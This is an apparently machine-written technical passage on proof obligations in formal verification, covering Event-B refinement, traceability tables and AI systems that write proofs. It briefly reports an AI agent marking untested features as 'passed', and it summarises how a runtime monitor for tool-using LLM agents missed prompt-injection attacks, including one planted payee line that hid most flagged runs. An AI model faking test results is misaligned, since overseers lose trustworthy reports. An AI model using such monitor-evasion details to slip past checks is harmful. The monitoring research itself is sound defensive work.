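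VDM is an older specification language whose operations have preconditions. In *Towards Operation Proof Obligation Generation for VDM*, Battle and Larsen (2025) extended a tool to derive obligations from the bodies of these operations, one for each path through the code. They ran it on 50 existing example specifications, and an automatic checker found that about 14% of the obligations failed. Most of the failures came from operations that lacked obvious constraints. One exposed a subtler error in a model of noughts and crosses, where the precondition for making a move was too weak.

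### Reserving the fee in advance

A better repair is to reserve the largest possible fee along with the price:

- Reserve(a): if a > 0 and s + r + a + 5 ≤ 100, r rises by a + 5.
- Confirm(a, f): if a > 0, a + 5 ≤ r and 0 ≤ f ≤ 5, s rises by a + f and r falls by a + 5.
- Cancel(a): if a > 0 and a + 5 ≤ r, r falls by a + 5.

All 12 obligations now hold:

| Event | Invariant 1 | Invariant 2 | Invariant 3 |
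|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 ≤ 100 | 0 ≥ 0 | 0 + 0 ≤ 100 |
| Reserve | s does not change | r + a + 5 ≥ r ≥ 0 | s + r + a + 5 ≤ 100 by the guard |
| Confirm | s + a + f ≤ s + a + 5 ≤ s + r ≤ 100 | r − a − 5 ≥ 0 by the guard | s + r + f − 5 ≤ s + r ≤ 100 |
| Cancel | s does not change | r − a − 5 ≥ 0 by the guard | s + r − a − 5 ≤ s + r ≤ 100 |

The repair lowers the largest possible purchase from 100 to 95. Any part of the 5 units that the shop does not charge becomes available again after Confirm. The proof also assumes that the shop never charges more than 5. This is an assumption about the agent's environment, so a contract or the payment system needs to support it.

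The invariants constrain only totals, so they allow a confirmation that matches no reservation. Two calls of Reserve(20) bring r to 50, and Confirm(45, 0) is then allowed even though nobody reserved money for a purchase of 45. The budget is safe, but a designer who wants each confirmation to match one reservation has to record individual orders and add an invariant about that record.

The model also assumes that s and r change at the same moment, but ordinary code changes them one after the other. Suppose s = 60 and r = 40, and the agent runs Confirm(35, 2). If the code lowers r first, r is briefly 0 and the total looks like 60. Another copy of the agent could reserve another 35 units plus the fee in that gap, and once the first copy has raised s to 97, the total is 137. Raising s first is safer, because the total then briefly looks too high and the other copy refuses to buy. A database transaction,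 which makes both changes at once, would match the model exactly.

### When the invariant is too weak

Suppose the designer of the repaired agent had thought only of invariant 1, that spending never exceeds the budget. That leaves four obligations, and the one for Confirm fails again. Its goal is s + a + f ≤ 100, but the only hypotheses are s ≤ 100 and the guard. A solver might return the counterexample s = 90, r = 50, a = 45 and f = 0, which takes spending to 135.

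This time the design is sound. The agent can't reach s = 90, r = 50, because s + r would be 140, and proving the full set of obligations showed that it never exceeds 100. Invariant 1 is true but not inductive, like "never stranded" for the corridor robot. In the first design, the agent could reach the counterexample in three steps. The failed obligation has the same event and invariant in both cases, so before changing the design, one has to check whether the agent can reach the state.

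Here the failed goal also leads to the missing invariant. In the worst case that the guard of Confirm allows, a = r − 5 and f = 5, so s becomes s + r. Spending then stays within 100 only if s + r is already at most 100, which is invariant 3.

Invariant 1 follows from invariants 2 and 3, since s ≤ 100 − r ≤ 100. Event-B lets the designer declare such a statement a theorem and prove it once from the other invariants, instead of once for every event. That would reduce the 12 obligations to nine, only one of which would have failed in the original design.

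### Feasibility

An action must have at least one possible outcome. The rule is

I(v), G(x, v) ⊢ ∃v′ · BA(x, v, v′)

or in words: whenever the invariants and the guard hold, some new values satisfy the description of the action. As *Modelling an Aircraft Landing System in Event-B (Full Report)* (2014) notes, this is trivial for actions that assign definite values, as all the agent's actions do.

The feasibility obligation matters when the designer describes a result without saying how to get it. Suppose the shop always charges a fee of at least 1, and the designer of the original agent makes Confirm set s to "some value from s + a + 1 up to 100". Invariant 1 is easy to prove, since the new value is at most 100 by definition. But if s = 60 and a = 40, the feasibility obligation fails, because no value is both at least 101 and at most 100. In the repaired design the same action would satisfy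 the obligation, because s + a + 5 ≤ 100 and so the range always contains a value.

Without this rule, an impossible action would preserve every invariant, including a false one. That happened in version 2.3 of Rodin, according to the Event-B wiki's *Revisiting Feasibility POs*. In a reduced version of the example, the detailed model set a variable w at the start to a number whose square is −1. The generated obligation was

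−(w′ · w′) = 1 ⊢ ∃w′ · w′ · w′ = −1

The hypothesis assumes that such a number exists, so the automatic provers accepted the faulty obligation and then a false invariant. Rodin's developers had added the extra hypotheses in 2007 so that users could reuse earlier feasibility proofs. They removed the circular hypothesis from this rule and from the well-definedness rule. Even a perfect proof checker would have accepted the faulty obligation, so the software that generates obligations is part of the trusted base.

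### Well-definedness

Every expression in a model must have a value. The agent's invariants use only addition and comparison, so they create no obligations of this kind. If the agent also counted its purchases in a variable n and had to keep the average s / n below 20, the designer would have to prove n ≠ 0. The obligation depends on the expression:

| Expression | What must be proved |
|---|---|
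| E / F | F ≠ 0 |
| f(E) | f is a function and is defined at E |
| card(S), the number of elements | S is finite |
| min(S), the smallest element | S has a smallest element |

The first three rows follow Abrial and Hoang. For min(S), their card requires only that S be a set of whole numbers with a lower bound. This is too weak as printed, because the empty set has lower bounds but no smallest element. An agent that picks the cheapest of its quotes could therefore meet the condition with no quotes. *BARReL* (Bergeron and Trélat, 2026) requires a smallest element to exist.

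For longer statements, one works out the condition from the parts. Maamria and Butler (2010), in *Rewriting and Well-Definedness within a Proof System*, write D(P) for the condition under which P is well defined, and for "and" they give

D(P ∧ Q) = (D(P) ∧ D(Q)) ∨ (D(P) ∧ ¬P) ∨ (D(Q) ∧ ¬Q)

"P and Q" is well defined if both parts are, or if one part is well defined and false. The statement n ≠ 0 ∧ s / n ≤ 20 is therefore well defined even when n = 0, because its first part is then well defined and false. A designer can often satisfy well-definedness obligations by adding a simple test like n ≠ 0 to a guard.

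Tools differ in how firmly they enforce the rule. Atelier B, an industrial tool for the B-Method, generates well-definedness obligations separately from the main ones. They do not cover expressions that a user introduces later during a manual proof, and Bergeron and Trélat found an example in which this gap led the prover to accept a contradictory assertion. Their library turns B obligations into Lean theorems, in which min takes both a set and a proof that the set has a smallest element. Lean rejects any use of min without that proof, even inside another proof. *pyeb* generates no well-definedness obligations and relies on the type system of Z3, where zero has the same type as every other whole number.

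### Decrease of a variant

The rules so far concern safety. To show that some events cannot go on forever, the designer chooses a variant n(v), a progress function like the corridor robot's charge, and proves two things for each of them:

I(v), G(x, v) ⊢ n(v) ∈ ℕ

I(v), G(x, v), BA(x, v, v′) ⊢ n(v′) < n(v)

The variant must be a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) whenever the event can happen, and the event must lower it. Event-B calls such events convergent. Other events may raise the variant.

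In the repaired agent, Confirm and Cancel are convergent with r as the variant. Invariant 2 ensures that r is a natural number, and both events lower it by a + 5, which is at least 6. Since r is at most 100, the agent can settle at most 16 orders before it must reserve again.

This does not prove that the agent will settle any order, because a convergent event may not happen. Nor does it prove that r returns to 0. If the agent reserves 10 and confirms a purchase of 5, r falls from 15 to 5, too little for another Confirm or Cancel. The remaining 5 units are stuck until the agent makes another reservation. An invariant about budgets cannot reveal this fault. Like the mismatched confirmations, it occurs because the model adds all reservations together.

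### A refinement with a cached total

Suppose now that looking up s and r is slow, so the agent keeps a cached total c, which is meant to equal s + r. In the more detailed model, Reserve(a) has the guard

a > 0 and c + a + 5 ≤ 100

Hoang gives the general obligation for a refinement:

I(v), J(v, w), H(y, w), R(y, w, w′) ⊢ ∃x, v′ · G(x, v) ∧ Q(x, v, v′) ∧ J(v′, w′)

Here v and x are the variables and parameters of the abstract model, and w and y are those of the detailed one. G and Q are the guard and action of the abstract event, and H and R are those of the detailed event. J is the gluing invariant, which relates the two sets of variables. This means that whatever the detailed event does, the abstract event could also have happened and produced a matching result.

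Proving that something exists is awkward for automatic provers, so Event-B asks the designer to name the matching values, called witnesses. The obligation then splits into simpler ones. In this example both models use the same a, s and r, and no witnesses are needed:

- Guard strengthening: I, J, H ⊢ G. If the detailed event can happen, so can the abstract one.
- Simulation: I, J, H, R ⊢ Q. What the detailed event does is something that the abstract event could do.
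- Preservation: the gluing invariant still holds afterwards.

For Reserve, guard strengthening means proving s + r + a + 5 ≤ 100 from c + a + 5 ≤ 100. This fails if nothing else is known about c. Suppose c = 50, the true total s + r is 90, and a = 20. The detailed guard is true, because 50 + 20 + 5 = 75, but the abstract guard is false, because 90 + 20 + 5 = 115. The agent could reach this state if another copy of it had just reserved 35 units plus the fee without updating the cache.

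The proof needs a gluing invariant that c is never below the true total:

s + r ≤ c

Then s + r + a + 5 ≤ c + a + 5 ≤ 100, so guard strengthening holds. Simulation follows immediately because both versions of Reserve add a + 5 to r.

The new invariant adds its own preservation obligations. At the start, c must be at least 0. Reserve raises the true total by a + 5, so it has to raise c by the same amount in the same step. Confirm changes the total by f − 5, which is never positive, and Cancel lowers it, so both can leave c unchanged. The cache may exceed the true total but must never fall below it. Every program that reserves money from this budget therefore has to update the cache.

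However, all these obligations also hold for an agent that stops working. Suppose c starts at 0 and the agent reserves 95 and then cancels. Then s and r are both 0, but c is still 100, and the agent can never buy anything again. Hallerstede points out in *On the Purpose of Event-B Proof Obligations* that guard strengthening holds even for a guard that is always false. Guard strengthening therefore needs a companion obligation, which Hallerstede calls enabledness. This requires that whenever the abstract event can happen, the detailed event or some other chosen event can happen too. Neither Abrial and Hoang's card nor the list in *pyeb* includes this obligation, so a designer who wants it may have to state it as a theorem.

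For functions with preconditions, the implication must run the opposite way. *Design Obligations for Software, with Examples from Data Abstraction and Adaptive Systems* (Shaw, 2025) gives Tony Hoare's rules for replacing an abstract function with a concrete one. They require the abstract precondition to imply the concrete one. If other programs called Reserve whenever s + r + a + 5 ≤ 100, it would have to work every time, which it could not guarantee if the cache were too high.

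The purchasing agent can meet the enabledness condition with a new event:

- Refresh: if c > s + r, c becomes s + r.

The obligation for Reserve is then

s + r ≤ c, s + r + a + 5 ≤ 100 ⊢ c + a + 5 ≤ 100 ∨ c > s + r

which holds because c either equals the true total or exceeds it. A new event must leave the abstract variables unchanged, and Refresh only changes c. To prove that the agent can't keep refreshing forever, the designer can use c − (s + r) as the variant. The gluing invariant makes it a natural number, and Refresh reduces it to 0. After a refresh, the agent that cancelled its order for 95 can place it again.

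## Numbering obligations and tracing them to requirements

The purchasing agent's 12 obligations fit in one table, but models with hundreds are common. Engineers therefore give each obligation a fixed name or number and record where it came from and whether anyone has proved it. They can then check that every requirement has an obligation and see which obligations are still unproved. Reviewers can sign off on a definite list, and after a change, engineers can see which proofs to repeat.

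### Requirements, properties, obligations and assumptions

Project documents often number four different things in the same way. For the purchasing agent, they are:

- **Requirement:** what people want, in ordinary language. "The agent must not spend more than its budget."
- **Property:** a formal version of a requirement, such as invariant 1, s ≤ 100.
- **Proof obligation:** one of the statements that must be proved for the model to have the property. Invariant 1 has four, one for the start and one for each event.
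- **Assumption:** something the proofs rely on but do not establish, such as the shop never charging a fee above 5.

Mixing them up makes progress hard to judge. Here, the 12 obligations cover only three properties, all serving a single requirement about the budget, so "12 out of 12 discharged" sounds more thorough than it is. If the limit on the fee is listed with the obligations, a reader may think somebody proved it.

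### Names that show where an obligation came from

Event-B's tools build each obligation's name from the model. ProB's documentation gives the example env_start_retracting/safety_inv1/INV, from a model of landing gear. The first part is the event, the second is the invariant, and INV stands for invariant preservation. Event-B's *Proof Obligation Names (Rodin User Manual)* lists other endings, including WD for well-definedness and THM for a statement derived from others.

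In this scheme, the obligation that Confirm preserves invariant 3 would be named Confirm/inv3/INV. Adding an event doesn't change this name, whereas it could shift all the later numbers in a list numbered from 1 to 12. But the name doesn't show which requirement the invariant came from, so the designer has to record that link separately. *An Approach of Requirements Tracing in Formal Refinement* (Jastram, Hallerstede and colleagues, 2010) reported preliminary results on tracing ordinary-language requirements into Event-B models at several levels of refinement. The level matters because a requirement may refer to something that isn't in the abstract model, such as the purchasing agent's cached total.

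### Thirty properties that nobody has proved yet

Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, number properties by the part of the system they describe. HP1 to HP16 are about a host agent, which splits a user's request into sub-tasks and passes them to other agents and tools. TL1 to TL14 are about the life of a single sub-task. All 30 are in temporal logic, where AG means "at every moment of every possible run" and AF means "eventually, whatever happens". In slightly simplified notation, three of them are:

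- HP1: AG(request ⇒ AF response). Every request eventually gets a response.
- HP10: AG(invoke(i) ⇒ completed(p) for every parent p of i). A sub-task starts only after the sub-tasks it depends on are complete.
- HP11: AG(response ⇒ invoked(i) for every sub-task i). The host agent responds only after it has started every sub-task.

The paper reports no proof or model-checking run for any of the 30 and leaves checking for violations to future work. It also assumes that the "validation module" correctly decides which outside agents and tools the host agent may use.

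Trying to prove these three properties would probably have exposed a conflict between them. Suppose one sub-task gathers market data and a second uses it to calculate risk. If the first enters the error state, it can never be complete, because TL9 makes that state permanent. HP10 then forbids starting the second sub-task, and HP11 forbids responding until that sub-task has started, but HP1 requires a response. The host agent could avoid the conflict by making a new plan, but none of the 30 properties requires it to.

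### Five rules for risky actions

The "obligations" O1 to O5 in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* are really properties. A monitor tests recorded runs against them, and nobody proves anything about the agent. Each one requires an earlier approval for a class of risky action:

- O1: deleting or cancelling something
- O2: switching off a protection
- O3: paying or transferring money
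- O4: sending data out
- O5: operating a device or changing settings

The rules were tested on three public benchmarks. The AgentDojo recordings used here show GPT-4o agents, some of them attacked through instructions planted in the data they read. STAC contains only attacks, each a chain of tool calls that look harmless individually. R-Judge contains records of agents at work, each labelled safe or unsafe.

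| Recorded runs | Flagged by at least one of O1 to O5 |
|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| Unsafe R-Judge records | 71 of 301 (23.6%) |
| Safe R-Judge records | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so these detection rates are weak evidence about the value of checking for them. Each rule therefore flagged every action in its class, as a list of risky keywords would have. This also caused the false alarms, because legitimate tasks involve sending emails and money too. Detection was much lower on R-Judge because most of its unsafe cases, such as leaked private information or dangerous advice, depend on the content of a message rather than the type of action. According to the paper, the five rules are suitable for picking out runs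 for human review, but not for blocking actions automatically.

The rules have another weakness when approvals do exist. In the version tested, one approval excuses every later risky action in the same run. In one STAC attack, the agent calls a tool named confirm_for_deletion and then deletes something. O1 raises no alarm, although the monitor keeps no record of what the confirmation was for. Permission to delete one file would equally excuse deleting another, or even making a payment. A safer rule ties the approval to a particular payee p and amount m:

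pay(p, m) ⇒ ONCE approve(p, m)

The paper recommends this, but the recordings lack the information to test it. The researchers instead tested a related rule that flags a transfer only if the payee does not appear in earlier account data. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, this rule produced false alarms in 6 of 25 harmless runs, compared with 11 for O3 alone, but detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. Twenty-five runs is a tiny sample, but across 700 harmless banking runs from many models, the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

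The new rule assumes that the record of past payees is genuine. When the researchers planted one line that listed the attacker as a past payee, 94% of the 403 flagged runs escaped detection. They then changed the rule to trust only answers to lookups the agent had actually made, and none escaped. An assumption this important needs its own number so people can find every result that depends on it.

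### Numbered requirements for an unmanned aircraft

Regulators certify an aircraft based on evidence that it meets their rules. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues tried to produce such evidence for the Executive, a program that makes a pilot's decisions in a simulated unmanned aircraft. They list 23 numbered properties, which they checked with a model checker rather than a proof assistant. The model checker, Agent JPF, runs the program itself and explores its branches.

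Numbers 1 to 7 come from the Rules of the Air, and 8 to 21 from interviews with experts about good airmanship. Number 22 restates number 5, the rule about keeping 500 feet from other aircraft, in terms of physical distances instead of a sensor's alert. Number 23 is about fuel readings.

The 23 numbers cover only 21 different requirements, because 5 and 22 share one and so do 20 and 21. Nor does each requirement have one formula. Number 4, which forbids moving around an aerodrome without permission, needs three, for taxiing, lining up and taking off. Numbers 1 to 3, all about avoiding collisions, have the same formula:

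□(B intruder ⇒ ◊B emergency-avoid)

Here □ means "always". If the Executive believes that another aircraft is on a collision course, it must eventually believe that it has switched to its emergency-avoidance phase.

Each entry in the list gives the requirement, the formula, and notes on why the formula is adequate and what it assumes. Requirement 1, for example, is that two aircraft approaching head-on must both turn right, but the formula doesn't mention a direction. It assumes that the route planner will choose to turn right and that the flight controls will carry out the turn.

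Webster and colleagues propose giving a regulator the model checker's output, the results from the more physical model, and a comparison of that model with a flight simulator. In the encounter they studied, the closest approach was 1,129 feet in the model but 820 feet in the simulator. When they gave the model a realistic turning rate, its closest approach fell to 929 feet. Both distances were above 500 feet, but the model's was still 109 feet too high. A regulator would need that difference along with the result for number 22.

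### A traceability table

A traceability table links each obligation to a hazard at one end and to the state of its proof at the other. If the designer of the repaired purchasing agent discharged most of the obligations with the SMT solver Z3, part of the table might look like this:

| Hazard | Requirement | Obligation | Method of discharge | Assumptions relied on | Status | Tool version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
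| H1: overspending | R1: spend at most 100 | Start/inv1/INV | SMT solver | None | Discharged | Z3 4.13.0 |
| H1 | R1 | Confirm/inv1/INV | SMT solver | A1: the fee is at most 5; A2: s and r change together | Discharged | Z3 4.13.0 |
| H1 | R1 | Confirm/inv2/INV | Written argument | A2 | Discharged | None |
| H1 | R1 | Confirm/inv3/INV | SMT solver | A1, A2 | Discharged | Z3 4.13.0 |
| H2: unapproved purchase | R2: no payment without earlier approval | None | None | None | Not covered | None |

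The last row shows that nothing in the model addresses R2. A list of the 12 discharged obligations would not have revealed this.

Software can enforce some of these links. *Nidus* (Gorinevski, 2026) describes a system that one company built using the system itself, with AI agents writing the code. It has 873 requirements and 238 obligations, many of which are about the records themselves. For example, PO-TRACE-01 is "Every requirement has a trace", and the system rejects any change that adds a requirement without a link to the design.

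To look for gaps, Gorinevski tried deleting each of 49 items from a test project. The system blocked 32 deletions. It allowed two of the 11 requirements and all five connections between components to be deleted. The connection deletions led to a new obligation. All ten obligations could also be deleted, because the test project lacked the setting that protects them.

The status column also needs protection from false entries. An AI agent in the same project submitted evidence marked "passed" for features it had never tested. The system now runs the tests and records the results in a single operation, so an agent cannot report a pass without running the tests.

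### What to prove again after a change

When the designer changed the purchasing agent to reserve the fee in advance, Reserve, Confirm and Cancel all changed. Each event has three obligations, so nine of the 12 had to be proved again. The other three, for the starting state, remained valid because they depend only on the initial values and the invariants. The old argument still works for two of the nine, Reserve/inv1/INV and Cancel/inv1/INV, because neither event changes s, but somebody has to check that or have a tool run the proofs again.

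A change to an invariant usually affects more obligations, because every invariant is a hypothesis in the obligations for every event. Cutting the budget from 100 to 80 would change invariants 1 and 3 and affect every obligation except Start/inv2/INV. Adding a fourth invariant creates four new obligations, but the old proofs remain valid because an extra hypothesis cannot break them.

If the shop raises its maximum fee to 8 and nothing else changes, all 12 proofs are still correct, but A1 is false. The assumptions column identifies the two affected obligations, Confirm/inv1/INV and Confirm/inv3/INV. Similarly, the tool versions column identifies the obligations that may be affected when somebody finds a fault in a tool, such as the faulty feasibility rule in Rodin 2.3.

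The unmanned aircraft example shows how easily people can overlook a dependency. Property 23 requires the Executive to eventually delete each belief about the fuel level, so that it does not act on an old reading. The model checker found that the Executive violated this property because it received fuel updates at three points in a flight but deleted the belief at only two. The fault had not appeared in simulated flights because the aircraft always had enough fuel.

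Webster and colleagues added the missing deletion and reported that property 23 then held. However, properties 17 to 19 require the Executive to have a fuel reading before it taxis, cruises or approaches to land. A repair that deletes fuel readings could violate these properties, so they should be checked again.

### How an assurance case uses the obligations

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers often draw it as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. For the purchasing agent, the top goal might be "the agent does not overspend". The tree would then have a subgoal for each invariant, supported by that invariant's four obligations and the solver's output. The case would also cite A1, with the shop's contract as evidence for it.

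In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) automate part of this for a robot that inspects a nuclear store. Whenever an engineer saves the file of properties, the software runs the probabilistic model checker PRISM and rebuilds the argument. Each property becomes a subgoal linked to its formula and result. They also plan to label each goal as valid, invalid or uncertain after a change to the system, and to reopen goals when monitoring shows that an assumption has failed. So far, they have built only the part used during design.

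The top goal that their software generates is that the robot has the listed properties. People still have to argue that these properties make the robot safe, and that each formula matches its description. One property's description is a guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers Caution mode, in which the robot slows down. The formula is

P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 ∧ sw = 1)]

This requires that, with probability 1, the robot is in Caution mode at least once while radiation is at the warning level. A robot that responded to one warning and ignored all the others could satisfy it. If PRISM returned "true", the assurance case would present that result as evidence for the much stronger guarantee.

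### When a requirement is missing

A traceability table can show that every listed requirement has an obligation, but not that the list is complete. The repaired purchasing agent can leave 5 units reserved with no order to use them, even though all 12 of its obligations hold. The designer never wrote down a requirement that settled orders should leave nothing reserved, so the table has no empty row to reveal the omission.

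The same problem limited O1 to O5. According to the paper, they missed 136 STAC chains because the final action was outside all five classes, for example editing a spam rule or changing a calendar. The confirmed deletion must be an exception. Four monitoring programs, one of them with a formally verified algorithm, flagged the same 347 chains. Their agreement is good evidence that they applied the five rules correctly, but it could not show that a sixth rule was needed.

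To look for missing requirements, a designer can list every tool that the agent can call and every variable that it can change, then ask which requirement covers each one. The tool for editing spam rules would have stood out in such a list. For the purchasing agent, asking what r should be when no orders are open would have revealed the stuck money.

Requirements can also come from interviews with people who do the job. Webster and colleagues used interviews to find requirements that the Rules of the Air leave out, such as checking the fuel before taxiing. They also had to write down things that nobody would tell a human pilot, such as requirement 16, which requires the Executive to stop trying to complete its mission once the mission is complete.

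## Discharging obligations automatically, by hand and with AI

Most obligations are easy to prove, but a few take nearly all the work. Engineers therefore try automatic solvers on everything first. For the obligations that remain, they add lemmas or strengthen the invariants, then turn to interactive proof. They use written arguments for claims that no tool can settle. These methods give reviewers very different kinds of evidence.

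### Solvers first

A tool usually starts by simplifying the goal. For the repaired purchasing agent, the goal of Confirm/inv3/INV becomes s + r + f − 5 ≤ 100. An SMT solver then tries to make the obligation false. It combines the hypotheses with the opposite of the goal and searches for numbers that satisfy all of them:

s + r ≤ 100, f ≤ 5, s + r + f − 5 > 100

The first two conditions rule out the third, so no such numbers exist and the obligation holds. Sometimes a solver stops without an answer or runs out of time, especially if the formula multiplies variables together or contains statements about every object of some kind. The obligation then remains unproved, even if it looks obvious.

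The evidence is the formula, the solver's version and settings, and its answer. A reviewer can run the solver again or try a different one, but usually has no argument to read.

### Lemmas and stronger invariants

When a solver fails on a true statement, it often lacks a fact that the designer never wrote down. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from etcd, a data store that runs on several servers. The servers elect a leader in numbered terms, and a candidate becomes leader once a quorum has voted for it. Any two quorums share at least one server. The property to prove is that two different servers never lead in the same term.

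This property is not inductive. Suppose server A leads term 5, and server B is a candidate in term 5 with votes from a quorum. There is only one leader so far, but B can become the second in one step. An AI agent found a stronger invariant that rules this state out:

- Every leader has votes from a quorum.
- Each server votes for at most one candidate in a term.

If A and B both led term 5, their quorums would share a voter, and that server would have voted twice. The agent's proof shows that the stronger invariant holds at the start, that every step preserves it, and that it implies the original property.

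It's worth testing a new invariant with a model checker before trying to prove it. Within some size limit, the checker can start from every state that satisfies the invariant and take one step. If it reaches a violation, the starting state shows what the invariant fails to exclude.

The size of each proof step also matters. TLAPS, the proof system for TLA+, turns steps into obligations and sends them to SMT solvers, Isabelle or a prover for temporal logic. In one of Cheng and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra found a promising argument that a database protocol keeps transactions in a consistent order. It proved the supporting lemmas, but then sent the whole preservation argument to a solver as one obligation. The solver could not discharge it, and Astra kept resubmitting it instead of breaking it up.

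This method gives a reviewer a list of lemmas and invariants, and a record of which depend on which. These are more informative than a solver's answer because they show why the design works.

### Interactive proof

Some goals need reasoning that solvers rarely attempt, such as induction over a list of any length. Suppose the purchasing agent now records each open order separately, so that every confirmation has to match a reservation. Each order reserves at least 6 units, including 5 for the fee. The designer wants to prove that n open orders reserve at least 6n units. In Lean, the theorem and its proof are:

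```
theorem six_each (orders : List Nat) (h : ∀ x ∈ orders, 6 ≤ x) :
    6 * orders.length ≤ orders.sum := by
  induction orders with
  | nil => simp
  | cons x rest ih =>
    have hx : 6 ≤ x := h x (by simp)
    have hrest : 6 * rest.length ≤ rest.sum :=
      ih (fun y hy => h y (by simp [hy]))
    simp only [List.length_cons, List.sum_cons]
    omega
```

The statement ends at `:= by`, and the remaining lines are the proof. The `induction` step splits the goal in two. For an empty list, `simp` reduces the goal to 0 ≤ 0 and closes it. The other case is a list made of one order x followed by the rest. Here Lean supplies the hypothesis `ih`, which says that the theorem already holds for the rest. The two `have` lines record that x is at least 6 and that the rest of the orders reserve at least 6 units each. After the second `simp`, the goal is

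6 × (length of rest + 1) ≤ x + sum of rest

and `omega`, an automatic procedure for whole-number arithmetic, derives it from those two facts. Since the agent never has more than 100 units reserved, it can have at most 16 open orders.

A reviewer doesn't need to follow each step of a proof that the kernel has accepted, but somebody has to read the theorem's statement and every definition it uses. The command `#print axioms six_each` lists the axioms the proof depends on and shows whether anyone left a gap in it.

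Proof assistants also have hammers, tools like Isabelle's Sledgehammer that search for proofs automatically. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) reports that the hammer for Rocq (formerly Coq) proves about 40% of Rocq's standard library unaided. The hammer does much worse on the specialised logics that researchers use for concurrent programs.

### Written argument

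*ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves claims about a system that sits between a language-model agent and the devices it controls. The agent proposes actions, and the system decides which ones may run and when the task counts as complete. Because a device's reply does not show that anything physically happened, the system records a certificate for an effect only when a suitable observation confirms it. In one example, the agent has to put an object in a cabinet and leave the cabinet closed.

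Their first theorem is that whenever the system authorises a claim of completion, the task's goals really hold. It rests on five assumptions, given here in simplified form:

- **A1:** The formal descriptions of the task and of each action's effects are correct.
- **A2:** The observations that the system accepts as evidence are true.
- **A3:** The initial certificates are true, and the system never relies on a certificate that has stopped being true.
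- **A4:** Every relevant action and every claim of completion goes through the system's rules, and the agent cannot overwrite the system's records.
- **A5:** If certificates cover every obligation on the task's list, the task's goal holds.

The proof is an induction over the system's steps. Its invariant is that every certificate the system currently treats as usable is true.

| What happens | Why the invariant still holds | Assumption |
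|---|---|---|
| The system starts | The initial certificates are true | A3 |
| The agent revises its plan, or a device receives a command or replies | These steps create no certificates | None |
| The system accepts evidence of an effect | The new certificate is true | A1, A2 |
| The surroundings change | The system stops using any certificate that is no longer true | A3 |
| Something tries to bypass the rules | Nothing can | A4 |

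The rules allow completion only when usable certificates cover the whole list and no action has an unresolved outcome. The invariant implies that those certificates are true, so the theorem follows from A5.

A3 is the most important assumption. In an Event-B model, a change in the surroundings would be an event with its own preservation obligation, like the corridor robot's delays. Here, A3 assumes what that obligation would require us to prove. Suppose a camera shows that the cabinet is closed, and somebody opens it just before the system declares the task complete. The declaration is false, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because A3 did not hold. To justify A3, whoever installs the system must ensure that the system learns of such changes before each decision, or that nothing can change between the observation and the decision. A2 is also demanding, but engineers can test it one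 sensor at a time, whereas A3 depends on everything that could disturb the scene.

The second theorem states when the system may repeat a physical action. It may retry if an observation shows that the earlier attempt failed, or repair a condition that once held and no longer does. The proof is short because these conditions are largely written into the rules. The theorem does not establish that repeating the action is safe. Li and colleagues point out that this requires a further assumption to cover cases such as an earlier command taking effect late.

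They also prove that no system can solve the underlying problem completely. Suppose a machine must release exactly one dose of a medicine, its reply gets lost, and no sensor can tell whether the dose came out. The controller has the same information either way. If it tries again, it may release two doses, but if it never tries again, the patient may get none. No possible controller can therefore guarantee truthful completion claims, no duplicates and eventual success all at once.

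A proof assistant could check the induction if it took A1 to A5 as hypotheses, and formalizing the proof would force someone to treat each of the system's nine rules separately. The proof assistant could not establish that A2 and A3 hold in a particular kitchen. The written proof doesn't cover the Python program that implements the rules, so the evidence for the program comes from tests. Under 17 simulated conditions, most of them with faults, the program sent no forbidden commands and finished all 14 runs that allowed completion. In a separate test with six new tasks, it failed one because it required an action to bring about something that was already true. The rules accept trusted evidence of initial conditions, so the program did not match them.

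A reviewer should expect a written argument to contain numbered assumptions, an explicit invariant and a case for every rule. Each case should list the assumptions it uses. The reviewer has to check the cases by hand and look for missing ones. Each assumption also needs its own evidence.

### What AI systems can now prove

AI systems can now do much of this work, but their success depends on how much of the proof's structure people supply. Two papers tested this in addition to those by Kan and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) tested it on programs in Dafny, and *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested it on whole software projects in Lean.

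| Test | What the AI system receives | What it has to supply | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (Rocq) | Each lemma's statement and the material around it | The proof | 4,257 of 4,257 lemmas |
| DafnyBench | A program and its specification | Loop invariants and other hints | 725 of 782 programs |
| Vero | Specifications and function signatures | All the code and proofs | 27 of 43 projects |
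| LCB-Pro-Dafny | A programming problem and its specification | The program and its proof | 141 of 250 problems |
| TLAPS-Bench | A model and a property | Invariants, lemmas and the proof | 31 of 70 properties |

Iris is a logic for verifying concurrent programs, and its proofs can take experts days. Kan and colleagues deleted the proof of every lemma in its four core modules and had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, write new ones. When Rocq rejected a proof, their software returned the failing line, the error and the remaining goal, and the agent could retry up to 30 times. The agent proved 79% of the lemmas on the first attempt and finished in about 380 hours. Earlier AI systems had proved 12% to 48% of the theorems in other, mostly easier Rocq collections.

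The original Iris proofs are public, so the model may have seen them in training. However, Kan and colleagues report that the new proofs differ from the originals, apart from trivial ones. The agent also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet ported to Lean. A more important qualification is that experts had already chosen the lemmas and put them in a workable order. The Lean version splits 49 Rocq lemmas into those 72 smaller ones, and the agent's first-attempt success rate was 90% on the smaller lemmas, compared with 76% on the Rocq originals.

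In TLAPS-Bench, the agents had to find the structure themselves. They could prove each property or refute it with a counterexample, and a property counted as solved if any of three runs succeeded. The costs below cover all three runs on all 70 properties.

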